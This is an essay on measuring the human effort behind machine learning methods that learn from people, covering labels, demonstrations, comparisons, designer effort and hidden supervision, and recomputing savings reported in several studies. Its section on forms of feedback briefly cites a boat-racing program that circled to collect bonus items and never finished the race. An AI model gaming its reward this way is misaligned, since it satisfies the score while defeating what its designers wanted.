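# Counting human effort when comparing machine learning methods that learn from people

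## Where human work enters a method that learns from people

Machine learning fits a computer program's behaviour to data instead of having someone write the behaviour by hand. Researchers compare learning methods on *benchmarks*. A benchmark is one or more fixed tasks with a fixed scoring rule. For example, it might consist of ten thousand photographs to sort into named categories, scored by the share that a program sorts correctly. Some methods learn from people, who supply the right answers or show what they want. Comparisons between these methods usually report a score and a count of labels, so a reader could easily mistake the labels for all of the human work.

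Researchers rarely report the human effort that goes into building and running an AI system. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists the resources such a system needs, including expert knowledge, human oversight and development time. It then checks which of these resources researchers had reported for about twenty systems that play Atari video games. They regularly reported data, computing and performance, but mostly left out the other items. Those systems learned from game scores, so human effort was probably a smaller share of the resources they needed than it is for a method that depends on human teachers.

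### The forms of feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a *reward function*, which is code that scores what the program does, with higher scores for better behavior. Writing a good reward function is hard. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that raised its score by circling forever to collect bonus items and never finished the race. The competition, set in the video game Minecraft, was meant to promote an alternative called *learning from human feedback*, which means training a system on information people give about what they want. "Feedback" here covers any such information, even if people give it before the system has done anything.

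The simplest kind of human input is a label, the right answer attached to one example. A physician who looks at a patient's test results and writes down the diagnosis produces one label.

A demonstration is a person doing the task while the system records it. Training a system to copy demonstrations is called *imitation learning*, or learning from demonstration (*Foundation Models in Robotics*, 2026). For the Minecraft contest, Shah and colleagues recorded people playing, storing their key presses and mouse movements twenty times a second, and trained a simple imitator on the recordings. When the task was to build a waterfall and photograph it, the imitator learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make one, probably because pouring the water takes up a tiny fraction of any recording.

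In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two attempts and picks the better one. Developers of chatbots use comparisons heavily: annotators choose between two answers to the same question, and the choices train a *reward model*, a learned program that predicts how much people would like an output and that replaces the handwritten reward function. The usual assumption, described in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, if R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

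$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. When one option's reward is one point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the choices people made.

A correction changes something the system has just done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives the example of pushing a robot into the correct position. Sporring's *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes another example in Cellpose 2.0, a program that outlines cells in microscope images. A person repairs the outlines it has drawn, the model retrains on the repaired version, and the two move on to the next image. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ties corrections to behaviour the person has observed. This affects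 the count of human effort, because someone must already have built or taught a system that works well enough to correct.

Each form of human input gives only partial information about what people want. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that demonstrations constrain the reward only along the path the expert took, and that a comparison ranks two attempts but doesn't settle trade-offs beyond them. An emergency stop, a rarer form, marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been better. People find comparisons easier to give than ratings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), but each comparison carries little information. Adding up demonstrations and comparisons as if they were equivalent therefore makes little sense, and converting between them takes some care.

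### One project from start to finish

Suppose a team wants a robot arm to load the dish rack in a canteen. The team is invented, but much of the same human work appears in *PACER* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a real robot arm that learns to approach parts of old computer motherboards so that they can be removed.

First the team has to choose the task and decide what counts as doing it, including whether glasses must go in upside down and whether a rack with one plate lying flat passes. Then someone builds the interface, which includes a hand controller for steering the arm and a screen where kitchen staff can mark a failed attempt. Several weeks may pass before anyone teaches the robot anything. This is *designer effort*, the time people spend building and adjusting a system for a task, including its rules, reward functions, prompts, interfaces and tuning.

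The team starts from a downloaded model that other people have already trained to turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Liu and colleagues also start from such a model. The team's model learned from many hours of demonstrations by people outside the team. Those hours are *inherited human work*, meaning effort that went into a dataset, a pretrained model or an AI labeller which a method reuses. The team pays little or nothing for them, which is the main reason people leave them out of the count.

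Staff then teach the arm by steering it through a few dozen racks, labeling its first solo attempts, and taking over when it gets stuck. *Teaching effort* is the time they spend producing labels, demonstrations, comparisons or corrections for training. In the motherboard project, an operator gave each attempt one of five outcome labels, such as success or near miss. After most kinds of failure, the operator immediately took the controls and showed the arm how to recover from where it had stopped.

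Some things are quicker to write down than to teach. A programmer on the dish project adds a rule that plates face the handle of the rack, and another that the arm slows down near glass. *Domain knowledge* is facts about the task that a designer writes in instead of having the system learn them, and a *hybrid system* combines learned parts with hand-programmed ones. Liu and colleagues wrote down geometric measures of a good approach, such as how far the tool moved towards its target and how close it ended up. Their method uses these measures to weight each recorded movement in training.

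The team then trains several versions with different settings and keeps the one that does best on a *validation set*, a collection of examples kept out of training and used only to choose between versions. People had to label those examples too. Labels, rewards or human judgments that help to choose settings or versions, but do not count as training data, are *hidden supervision*. They are hidden in the sense that a tally of the training data misses them, even when researchers report them openly. Liu and colleagues, for example, report that they trained one version for each of eight settings and chose among them with held-back data, which included human corrections and demonstrations.

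Finally, someone judges the result. Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials on arrangements of parts that they had kept out of training and tuning. The arm succeeded in 87, compared with 54 for a version they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This kind of judging measures the system without shaping it, but only if the team leaves the system alone afterwards. If the dish-rack team watches the final trials, changes a setting and runs them again, its judgments have become hidden supervision. Competition organisers sometimes add a *retraining check*, rerunning an entrant's training code under fixed limits to verify that the entrant followed the rules.

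Most of these items also differ in how often they recur. People can reuse the hand controller for the next task, so building it is *one-off effort*. The demonstrations with plates will not help much with folding towels, so they are *per-task effort*, which people must repeat for every new task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues calculate total cost by adding a one-time system cost to an application cost for each use. In their speech recognition example, engineers trained some early systems once, but thousands of users then each needed extra hours of customisation. As the number of uses grows, the system cost per use approaches zero, while the application cost per use remains. Handwritten reward functions in robotics also require per-task effort, since a general-purpose robot needs a new one for every task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026)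 reviews 114 attempts to replace them with reusable learned reward models.

### Hours, knowledge and money

In *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, Turney long ago separated the cost of the teacher who supplies labels from three kinds of human work: finding good features (the measurements that describe each example), setting parameters and building in domain knowledge. Turney knew of no attempt to measure any of the three.

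Part of the difficulty is that effort, the hours people spend, is different from knowledge, which is what those hours put into the system. The rule about plates facing the handle takes two minutes to write and may save fifty demonstrations. A labeller could spend two days marking near-identical photographs of clean plates and add almost nothing. Limiting hours therefore does not limit knowledge, and a project that bans handwritten knowledge can still take many hours of work.

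Ordinary test scores do not separate the two either. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation, the ability to handle new situations. "System-centric" generalisation covers situations that are new to the system, while "developer-aware" generalisation covers those that are new to its developer as well. A benchmark with new test images measures the system-centric kind, so the system's score also reflects whatever its developer already knew and wrote into it. Who does the work also matters. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argues that a given level of performance represents more progress if a non-expert can reach it than if a graduate student has to fit the algorithm to the task.

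Money is a third quantity, and it can move while the hours stand still. Neves, Gama and Garcia (2026), in *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI*, followed six students who built a software assistant with heavy use of AI tools. The students logged 35.2 hours. The estimate for professionals working without AI was 329 hours. The first analysis put the ratio of costs at 19.4 to 1, and the published one puts it at 9.9 to 1. In between, the researchers had found two pricing errors: they had charged for AI by volume when the students had a flat subscription, and they had used wages from richer regions. Neither correction touched the logged hours. (The 329 hours are a guess made afterwards about work nobody did, so even 9.9 is a rough figure.)

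An accurate money figure can also leave out most of the human work. In *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026), manual transcription of old directories costs €14.70 a page and machine processing costs three or four cents, a ratio of more than 400. According to the accompanying note, the machine figure excludes engineering, review, model development and help from coding agents. The machine charges for all 2,242 pages come to less than €100, which would not pay for many hours of an engineer's time. Machine processing may well still be far cheaper when the excluded work is counted, but the ratio of 400 does not measure the full difference in cost.

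AI agents now do some of the engineering too, which adds another unit for measuring effort. *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer* (2026) reports engineering effort in tokens, the small chunks of text that the agents produced, and acknowledges that tokens omit the human work of preparing the workbench. That preparation is designer effort, even if people typed little afterwards.

### Two methods with the same score

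In a simplified example, two methods both score 80% on the same test. Method A used 10 hours of labelling and no other human work. Method B used 2 hours of labelling, 30 hours of engineering, and 1,000 labelled validation examples to pick the best of 20 settings. If people label 100 examples an hour, the validation set took 10 hours to label.

| What the count includes | Method A | Method B | Less human time |
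|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 10 hours | 2 hours | B |
| Training and validation labels | 10 hours | 12 hours | A |
| Training labels and engineering | 10 hours | 32 hours | A |
| All of it | 10 hours | 42 hours | A |

A paper that reports only a score and a count of training labels would make B look five times more efficient, even though B's validation set is five times the size of its training set. The ranking in the second row also depends on labeling speed. If people can label 200 validation examples an hour, the validation set takes 5 hours, B's labels take 7 hours in total, and B is ahead again. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest separately plotting performance and each resource a method requires. They would call a method an improvement for a group of users if it reaches a combination those users value and could not get before. By that standard, neither A nor B replaces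 the other. Which one to prefer depends on what the count is for.

A canteen that wants one rack loaded should count all the hours it will have to pay for and choose A, which takes 10 hours against B's 42. If a public dataset supplies the validation labels for free, B's total falls to 32 hours. A is still the better choice, unless labelling needs specialists whose time costs several times as much as an engineer's.

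Someone choosing a research direction cares more about the tenth task than the first. If B's engineering and chosen settings carry over to new tasks, B takes 40 hours once and 2 hours per task, while A takes 10 hours per task. Their totals are equal at five tasks, and at twenty B needs 80 hours to A's 200. But if the settings have to be chosen again for each task, with new validation labels, B takes 30 hours once and 12 hours per task, so it always needs more time than A. The only way to find out which is true is to try B on a second task, because the 80% scores don't show it.

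Comparing algorithms means asking whether B's learning procedure gets more out of each label. The figures above cannot settle this, because the engineering or the search over 20 settings might account for B's whole advantage. A researcher would have to give A the same 30 hours and the same validation set, or take both away from B. With everything else equal, the number of training labels is the right count to use. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction about the cost of running AI systems. Researchers comparing models have good reason to avoid dollar figures, since prices fall over time and large companies get better ones, but dollar cost is the right measure for a developer choosing a model to build into a product.

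## Labels, hours and money as measures of teaching effort

The two methods in the last example were easy to compare because every item was measured in hours. Real studies use several units for teaching effort, and the choice of unit can change how large a saving looks.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained programs to play nine Atari games without seeing the score. In some runs, hired contractors compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the program's play. A full run used 6,800 comparisons. The researchers assumed a speed of 750 comparisons an hour, which makes about nine hours of work. That work costs $136 at $15 an hour and $907 at $100 an hour. The contractors labelled a new batch about every six hours while the program trained, so a run also interrupted them around 42 times over ten days.

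Labels, hours and money are each incomplete measures of teaching effort. The label count doesn't measure how much the program learns from each label. In games where points are rare, such as Private Eye, often neither clip in a pair contains any scoring, so the correct label is that the clips are equally good, and the program learns little from that label.

Counting hours treats everyone's time as equal. The study also used demonstrations from an expert game tester, and an hour of a beginner's play would not have replaced an hour of the tester's. The total also depends on which pauses are counted. Sporring describes a physician who outlined hearts in 933 scans while a program learned from the corrections. The last ten scans took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand, but the timer left out any pause of 20 seconds or more. Those pauses may have included time spent thinking about the scans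 as well as breaks.

Measuring effort in money lets us add the tester's hour to the contractor's, but the total can change while the hours stay the same, as with the students' software project.

A count of interruptions doesn't reflect how long each session lasts. On the schedule Ibarz and colleagues used, the first batch after training began would have held roughly 560 comparisons, or 45 minutes of work, and the last fewer than 60, or five minutes. Still, someone who has to interrupt other work 42 times loses more than the minutes spent labelling, and a total in hours doesn't include that loss.

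Reported mental load is people's own rating of how demanding the work was. It can reflect strain that hours don't measure, but ratings can't be added up as hours can. A person who rates ten minutes of comparisons as easy may give the same rating after nine hours, or may rate the work as much harder, and neither rating shows how much work was done.

### Game scores plotted against hours

Ibarz and colleagues were early in plotting performance against human hours. They put comparisons and demonstrations on one axis by counting 750 comparisons as an hour and each demonstration as its playing time. The demonstrations total between 12 and 84 minutes per game. The researchers tested four numbers of comparisons, from 1,133 to 6,800, or 1.5 to 9 hours.

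Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance, but the effect varied a lot between games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, programs that learned from comparisons alone made no progress with any of the four amounts, so the time saved by demonstrations can't be expressed as a ratio. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the tester played rather poorly and the program was partly trained to copy that play.

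In the game Q\*bert, demonstrations reduced the number of labels needed sixfold but the hours of human effort only threefold. With demonstrations, 1,133 comparisons gave a better result than 6,800 without them. The demonstrations took 84 minutes to record, so the total human time was about 2.9 hours with them and 9.1 hours without.

The same study also produced labels that took no human time. The researchers paired clips of the program's early play with clips from the demonstrations and automatically marked the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labelled pairs in a full run. They helped in the three games where exploring is hardest and hurt in Breakout, where the tester's play was weak. Anyone counting labels would have to decide whether to include these pairs, but they add nothing to a count of human hours.

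### The memory-annotation calculation

A conversion to hours can still go wrong if it leaves out part of what a method needs. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (Yue, Liu and Stone, 2024) studies tasks that require memory. In one, Mortar Mayhem, the program sees ten commands and must then carry them out in order on a small grid. Ordinary demonstrations record what the expert saw and did, but not what they were remembering at each step.

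Yue and colleagues therefore add a second kind of teaching. In a recorded demonstration, an annotator clicks on the frame where a command appeared and then on the frame where the expert used it. The program is a transformer, a neural network with attention weights that set how much each earlier moment affects the current decision. Training penalises the network when it gives the earlier frame too little attention weight at the later frame.

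The annotations work well. With 4,000 demonstrations, 400 of them annotated, the program succeeded every time. An ordinary transformer needed 16,000 demonstrations to do the same. Yue and colleagues also timed people on ten demonstrations per task. In Mortar Mayhem, recording took 50 seconds per demonstration and annotating took 126.6. From these figures they calculate that one annotation is worth 40 demonstrations and saves human time 16-fold:

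$$\frac{16{,}000}{400} = 40, \qquad \frac{40 \times 50}{126.6} \approx 16$$

The mistake is in the first fraction. It credits the annotations with all 16,000 demonstrations, but the annotated method also trains on 4,000. The annotations replaced the other 12,000, which makes each one worth 30 demonstrations:

$$\frac{16{,}000 - 4{,}000}{400} = 30, \qquad \frac{30 \times 50}{126.6} \approx 12$$

The 12-fold saving applies only to the work added after the first 4,000 demonstrations. Someone starting from nothing also has to record those, which takes 55.6 hours. Annotating 400 of them takes another 14.1 hours, for a total of 69.6 hours. Recording 16,000 demonstrations takes 222.2 hours, so the saving in total human time is about threefold. The same corrections apply to a second task, Hallway, where the program has to remember an object and find its match.

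| | Mortar Mayhem | Hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations needed without annotations | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Demonstrations needed with annotations | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Demonstrations annotated | 400 | 250 |
| Saving as published | 16-fold | 14-fold |
| Saving compared with recording the extra demonstrations | 12-fold | 7-fold |
| Total human time without and with annotations | 222.2 and 69.6 hours | 35.8 and 20.4 hours |
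| Saving in total human time | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |

The 12-fold figure applies to a team that already has 4,000 demonstrations and is choosing between 14 hours of annotating and 167 hours of recording more demonstrations. For a team with no data, the threefold figure applies. I can't think of a decision for which 16 would be the right number.

 

A program generated both the demonstrations and the annotations used in training, so no one spent these hours. Only the timings come from people. Human annotators would also make mistakes. When Yue and colleagues shifted the remembered frame by random errors of about two time steps, average success in Hallway fell from 99.9% to 82%, though results varied widely between runs.

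### Hands-on time and elapsed time

Timings from real robots also raise the question of whether to count the time a person spends waiting. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a robot shows its plan to a teacher when the robot is unsure. The teacher can approve the plan (validation) or give the correct action by clicking on an image (annotation). If the plan is wrong but would have suited a different command, the teacher can also save it as an example of that command (relabelling).

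Luijkx and colleagues timed validation, annotation and relabelling from a 45-minute recording of a robot putting bolts into a model engine. Validation took 3.7 seconds on average, annotation 7.0 and relabelling 7.5, so approving a plan took about half as long as correcting it. But each validation or annotation also involves about 33 seconds of resetting the parts, issuing the command, computing a plan and moving the arm. With that included, validation takes about 37 seconds and annotation only slightly longer, at about 40. Relabelling needs no extra robot movement, so it stays at about 8 seconds and becomes the quickest of the three.

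Whether ASkDAgger saves effort depends on how much effort each type of response takes, because it replaces many annotations with validations and relabellings. Luijkx and colleagues compared it with similar methods on simulated tasks under three assumptions about that effort. When only annotations counted, ASkDAgger had a clear advantage. When validations counted as much as annotations and relabelling counted for almost nothing, the methods performed about equally on familiar objects for the same effort. When all three counted equally, ASkDAgger took the most effort to train on those objects. It did better on unfamiliar objects under all three assumptions. The times of 37, 40 and 8 seconds are closest to the second assumption, so the main reason to use ASkDAgger on this robot is its performance on unfamiliar objects.

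The gap between hands-on and elapsed time is much wider in *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (Oh, Murooka and colleagues, 2026). A person demonstrates a task once and marks spheres of free space around key points of the movement. The robot then generates more training movements by itself inside those spheres. In simulation, collecting 100 movements this way took 17.77 minutes, compared with 30.50 minutes when a person demonstrated all of them. On a real robot, collecting 30 movements took 5.40 minutes, compared with 11.50 minutes when a person demonstrated them all.

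Those figures amount to savings of 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold. The person's own share of the work, however, was only about 46 seconds in simulation and 54 seconds on the real robot. Counting just that, the savings are about 40-fold and 13-fold. Which pair of numbers applies depends on whether the person can walk away while the robot moves. The spheres are there to prevent collisions, which makes leaving more plausible, but a workplace that requires an operator beside a moving arm gets only the smaller saving. (Neither pair includes building the 3D interface for marking the spheres, which is designer effort.)

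### Return on human effort

When a few people look after many robots, waiting for any one robot matters less, because the person can help another in the meantime. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure for this situation in *Fleet-DAgger*. They call it return on human effort, and it divides what the robots achieve by the help they receive:

$$\text{ROHE} = \frac{M}{N}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_t r_t}{1 + \sum_t h_t}\right]$$

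Here M is the number of people and N the number of robots. At each time step t, r is the robots' total reward and h is the number of people helping a robot. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over runs, and the 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. The factor M/N converts the totals into reward per robot and effort per person.

Hoque and colleagues compared rules for deciding which robots get help, using 100 simulated robots. Their best rule had a return on human effort up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. They also ran a block-pushing experiment with four real robot arms and two remote supervisors.

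Because the measure is a ratio, it can favor a fleet that earns much less reward. Suppose two fleets have the same numbers of people and robots. One earns 100 units of reward with 9 steps of help, and the other earns 1,000 units with 199 steps. Without the factor common to both, the first scores 10 and the second 5, although the second earned ten times the reward. A warehouse with orders to fill would probably prefer the second. The formula also gives every step of help the same weight, whether the person is nudging a box or working out why an arm has jammed.

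### Label design and annotator skill

How long a label takes depends partly on what the annotator has to record. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, tested ways of labelling robot videos with how far the task has progressed. Twelve annotators worked on 100 recordings. Giving numerical progress scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, while marking where each subtask ended and where the robot was doing badly took 1.5 minutes.

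Two other people reviewed each annotation, and they accepted 76% of the numerical ones and 90% of the others without changes. If annotators redid every rejected annotation from scratch, at the same speed and with the same chance of rejection, each accepted minute would take 3.4 minutes of work for numerical annotations and 1.7 for the others. The saving would grow from 1.7-fold to about twofold. These figures exclude the reviewers' time.

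Marking only the ends of subtasks was the fastest option, at 1.1 minutes per minute of video and 96% acceptance. But those labels cannot show that the robot dropped a screw halfway through a subtask and had to start again, so they suit only recordings in which little goes wrong.

In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark whether the robot was progressing, regressing or doing neither. In a study with five annotators, they completed 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they marked subtask boundaries. Cao and colleagues found that marking boundaries took less time than marking the quality of the robot's actions (1.1 minutes compared with 1.4). These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, interfaces and exact questions differed, but they suggest that labelling speed in one project is a poor guide to labelling speed in the next.

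Mao and colleagues also trained a model on the human labels, and it labelled more than 400,000 samples in eight hours. They report a speedup of more than 133-fold over human baselines, but that figure matches a comparison with another automatic labeller, which labelled about 3,000. Compared with the human rates, the speedup would be 1,600-fold or 4,000-fold. None of these ratios measures how much teaching effort was saved, because people first had to label the examples used to train the model.

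There is less evidence on mental load. Mao and colleagues say that their three-way labels demand little mental effort, but they measured output per shift rather than effort itself. Luijkx and colleagues leave studies of mental load to future work.

### Why fewer labels may not save time

In *active learning*, the program chooses which examples people should label, usually those for which its predictions are least certain. This often reduces the number of labels needed, but these examples can take people longer to label. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen sentences take 6 seconds each to label, and 500 difficult ones improve the program just as much but take 14 seconds each. Active learning then halves the number of labels but raises the labeling time from 100 minutes to about 117. Any time the annotator spends waiting for the program to retrain and pick the next batch adds to this total.

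Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008), in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*, studied real annotators and warned that when some examples take more effort to label than others, labelling fewer examples does not guarantee less total effort. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How Well Does Active Learning Actually Work?*, timed an expert and a non-expert annotating texts to document a language. The expert did best when the program chose the examples for which its predictions were least certain. The non-expert did best with randomly chosen examples and labels suggested by the program. The study shows that the better method can depend on who is labelling, but with one annotator of each kind, it does not establish how experts and non-experts differ in general.

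Choosing which examples people label does not always reduce the number of labels needed. Ibarz and colleagues report that selecting clips by the program's uncertainty worked no better than selecting them at random and slowed training.

Studies of image labelling show similar gaps between counts and time. Sporring reports that one annotator using Cellpose 2.0, the cell-outlining program, drew 167 objects by hand instead of 663 in one test and 158 instead of 897 in another. These counts leave out the time the annotator spent inspecting and correcting the program's outlines. In a study of another program, RootPainter, two annotators spent equal time either correcting the program's mistakes or labelling images densely. Corrections led to measurements that fitted the reference values slightly better (an R² of 0.80 against 0.75, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the difference was not statistically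 significant.

However, a slower learning algorithm can save people time overall. Sporring also describes a test in which ten people used Crayons, an early tool, to train a program to recognise skin in images. One algorithm updated quickly, while the other took longer but generalised better from each example. People finished in three to four minutes with the slower algorithm and needed more than ten with the faster one.

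### Simulated annotators

Many of the experiments above used a program in place of a human teacher. This is cheap and lets researchers repeat an experiment many times, but they have to assume how much effort a human teacher would need.

In most of the Atari runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues converted those labels to hours at an assumed rate of 750 an hour, so most of the hours they plotted don't represent time people spent labeling. The assumed speed affects the conclusions. In the Q\*bert example, at 750 comparisons an hour, demonstrations reduced the total from 9.1 hours to 2.9, about threefold. At 375 an hour, the totals are 18.1 and 4.4 hours, a reduction of about fourfold. At 1,500 an hour, the reduction is about twofold.

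A simulated teacher can also do things that a person can't. In the simulated ASkDAgger tasks, the teaching program checked a plan by carrying it out and then restoring the scene. A human teacher has to judge the plan by looking at it, which takes longer in some tasks than in others, and will sometimes make mistakes.

Real people also give different answers from simulated labellers. The contractors in the Atari study mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs, and programs trained on their comparisons did clearly worse in three games. Not all of the errors came from carelessness, because in Pong and Breakout the contractors favoured clips in which the program hit the ball, which is not the same as scoring. A very small number of simulated comparisons was enough to solve Pong, but with human comparisons the program kept improving as the contractors gave more. Converting the simulated labels to hours would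 therefore have underestimated the human time that Pong needed, even if a rate of 750 labels an hour was exactly right.

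## Writing rules or labelling data with the same number of hours

The people whose hours have been counted so far spent them teaching, but they could have spent some of them writing rules, as the programmer on the dish-rack project did for plates and handles. To find out which is the better use of an hour, an experimenter would give two similar groups the same starting material and the same time, then score their results on the same test. Researchers seldom run this experiment, but Ngai and Yarowsky (2000) came close in *Rule Writing or Annotation*.

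### A timed trial on noun phrases

Their task was base noun phrase chunking, which means putting brackets around the simplest noun phrases in a sentence, those with no smaller noun phrase inside. "The man ran" becomes "(The man) ran". Some cases are less obvious: "New York Friday" is two phrases. The score is the F-measure, which combines precision P (the share of a system's brackets that are right) with recall R (the share of the right brackets that it finds):

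$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect system scores 100. The right answers came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that people had already marked up for grammar.

Seven graduate students in computer science each practised for about 15 minutes, then bracketed ten batches of 50 sentences by hand. The sentences were chosen by active learning. Three versions of a learning program, trained on different parts of the annotations so far, bracketed the remaining text, and the student received the 50 sentences where their bracketing differed most. A batch took 17 minutes on average, so all ten took nearly three hours. The learning program, an existing design by Ramshaw and Marcus, turned the annotations into an ordered list of rules.

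Another 17 computer science students wrote rule lists. A typical rule brackets a word such as "the" together with the adjectives and nouns that follow it. The students worked for as long as they liked, from 1.5 to 9 hours, with an average of 5. The website logged every change, so Ngai and Yarowsky could work out how good each list was at any minute. Both groups could consult the same 100 correctly bracketed sentences.

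Ngai and Yarowsky then compared all seven annotators with the best six rule writers. After 100 minutes, the annotators' systems scored higher (p < 0.02), and they stayed ahead until at least 2.5 hours (p < 0.05). Beyond that, the rule writers' scores varied too much for the difference to be significant, though the annotators' average was still higher.

The annotators' own accuracy limited the accuracy of their systems. At the end, each annotator bracketed 100 sentences from the test set, and their scores ranged from 83.9 to 92.9. Each trained system scored close to its annotator. Training can average out occasional slips, but it can't correct an annotator's mistaken idea of what a noun phrase is, so more hours from the weakest annotator would probably have gained little. Faster annotators tended to produce worse systems for the same number of sentences, but they were much more competitive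 for the same number of minutes.

### How fair the trial was

Choosing the best six of 17 rule writers favoured rule writing, which makes the annotators' win more convincing. However, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how a typical rule writer would compare.

The 100 shared sentences are more of a problem. The learning program could train on them immediately, so the annotators' systems scored higher before anyone had annotated anything. The rule writers had to read the sentences and think of rules first. Part of the annotators' early lead therefore came from work they had not done.

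The way time was recorded may also have slightly favoured annotation. The computer took about three minutes to choose each new batch, which Ngai and Yarowsky describe as a rest break. If the recorded times leave out those breaks, 2.5 hours of annotating took the student nearly three hours.

Because the rule writers chose their own hours, the results for long sessions come only from people who were willing to continue. The annotators had a fixed number of sentences, so the fast ones had finished while the slow ones were still working. Ngai and Yarowsky think the trends would continue, but we can't tell from the trial what happens after ten or twenty hours.

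All the participants were students, and the annotators had no formal training in linguistics. Experts might have done better at both jobs, perhaps especially at writing rules, which requires knowing the grammar, using a pattern language and remembering how earlier rules affect later ones.

It also matters that there was only one task. The year before, in *Man vs. Machine*, Brill and Ngai had given 11 students the same bracketing problem as homework. The students could study 25,000 words of correctly bracketed text and spent about six hours each. The best rule list scored 88.4, compared with 89.0 for Ramshaw and Marcus's program after training on the same text.

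Almost all of the difference came from rare phrases. For types of phrase that appeared at least six times in the training text, the top three students found 93.5% and the program found 93.7%. For rarer types, the students found 54.8% and the program found 62.8%. The students wrote 36 rules on average and skipped rules that would fix only a few cases, whereas a program can easily learn hundreds of such rules. A task with fewer rare cases might therefore suit rule writers better than this one did.

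Brill and Ngai put the labour cost of a rule list at about $40 and argued that this challenges the claim that learning programs are easier to move to new tasks. But the $40 leaves out the cost of bracketing the 25,000 words of text. At 25 words a sentence, that is 1,000 sentences, which would take nearly six hours to bracket at the speed of the later annotators. Anyone who had paid for that text could train the program on it and score 89.0 without writing a rule. The 1999 study therefore compares two ways of using the same labels. The rule writers in the 2000 study had only 100 sentences, so that study comes much closer to comparing rules with labels.

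### Putting a price on both

Ngai and Yarowsky also proposed a formula for the cost in money of using method M for T hours:

$$\text{Cost}(M,T) = I_M + S \times A + T\,(L_M + K_M)$$

I is the cost of building the annotation or rule-writing tool. S is the number of correctly labelled starting sentences and A the price of each one. L is the hourly wage and K the hourly cost of computing. (The paper has a plus sign between S and A, but that would add a number of sentences to a price.)

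They assumed a wage of $12 an hour for both jobs. Computing added $0.24 an hour for annotation and $0.12 for rule writing. They treated the tools as already paid for, and the starting sentences cost the same either way. On those assumptions, 2.5 hours of annotating costs $30.60 and 2.5 hours of rule writing costs $30.30, so comparing costs gives the same answer as comparing hours.

Other assumptions can change that. If rule writers earn $24 an hour because they have to be programmers, $30.60 pays for only 1.3 hours of their time. But if the annotation tool takes 40 hours longer to build than the rule-writing tool, that adds $480 at $12 an hour, as much as the annotation for 16 systems. A team that needs one system should then write rules, unless someone else has already built the annotation tool.

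The formula also leaves out what happens after the system is finished, when labels are easier to build on than rules. People can pool annotations from several annotators and retrain on them when a better algorithm appears. Two people's rule lists are hard to merge because each rule depends on those before it. A rule list also improves only when someone revises it.

### Rules that produce labels

Later systems can use rules that are sometimes wrong. A *labelling function* is a short piece of code that either labels an example or abstains. To find married couples in news articles, someone might write a function that answers yes when the word "wife" appears between two names. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that runs many such functions over unlabelled text, estimates each one's accuracy from how often the functions agree, and trains a model on the combined labels.

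Ratner and colleagues tested their system at a workshop for researchers who had little or no experience with it. Fifteen attended, and 14 wrote labelling functions for the married-couples task. The first day had seven hours of teaching and practice, including 2.5 hours for writing functions. For comparison, Ratner and colleagues trained models on 2,500 labels from online workers, which would take about seven hours at 10 seconds a label. The participants' models had an average F-measure of 30.4, against 20.9 for the models trained on hand labels. Eight of the 14 participants' models matched or beat those trained on hand labels.

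The published summary says that participants built models 2.8 times faster and improved performance by 45.5%. These figures seem to count time differently. The 45.5% compares performance of 30.4 after the full seven-hour day with 20.9 after seven hours of labelling. The 2.8 is 7 divided by 2.5, which leaves out the other 4.5 hours of the day. A newcomer with one task gets a better model from the same seven hours but saves no time. The 2.8 applies to someone who has already taken the course.

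Nobody in the study actually chose between the two jobs. The labels came from online workers and the functions from researchers, whose time costs more. The 2,500 labels were also a random sample, and only about 8% of the pairs of names in this task are married couples, so a typical sample contained around 200 positive examples. Active learning might have found more useful ones. In simulations, Ngai and Yarowsky found that it roughly halved the data needed. But another detail favoured hand labelling. Three workers judged each example and the majority decided, so if the 2,500 labels were majority verdicts, they took about 21 hours of work. (Participants also had a small labelled set for checking their functions, which is not in the seven hours.)

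Skill made a large difference to the scores. Participants scored between 12.0 and 48.7, while the researchers' own 11 functions scored 54.2. *Snorkel* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives the same score of 54.2 for a model trained on hand labels. If workers labelled all 22,195 pairs in the training set, they spent at least 62 hours on it.

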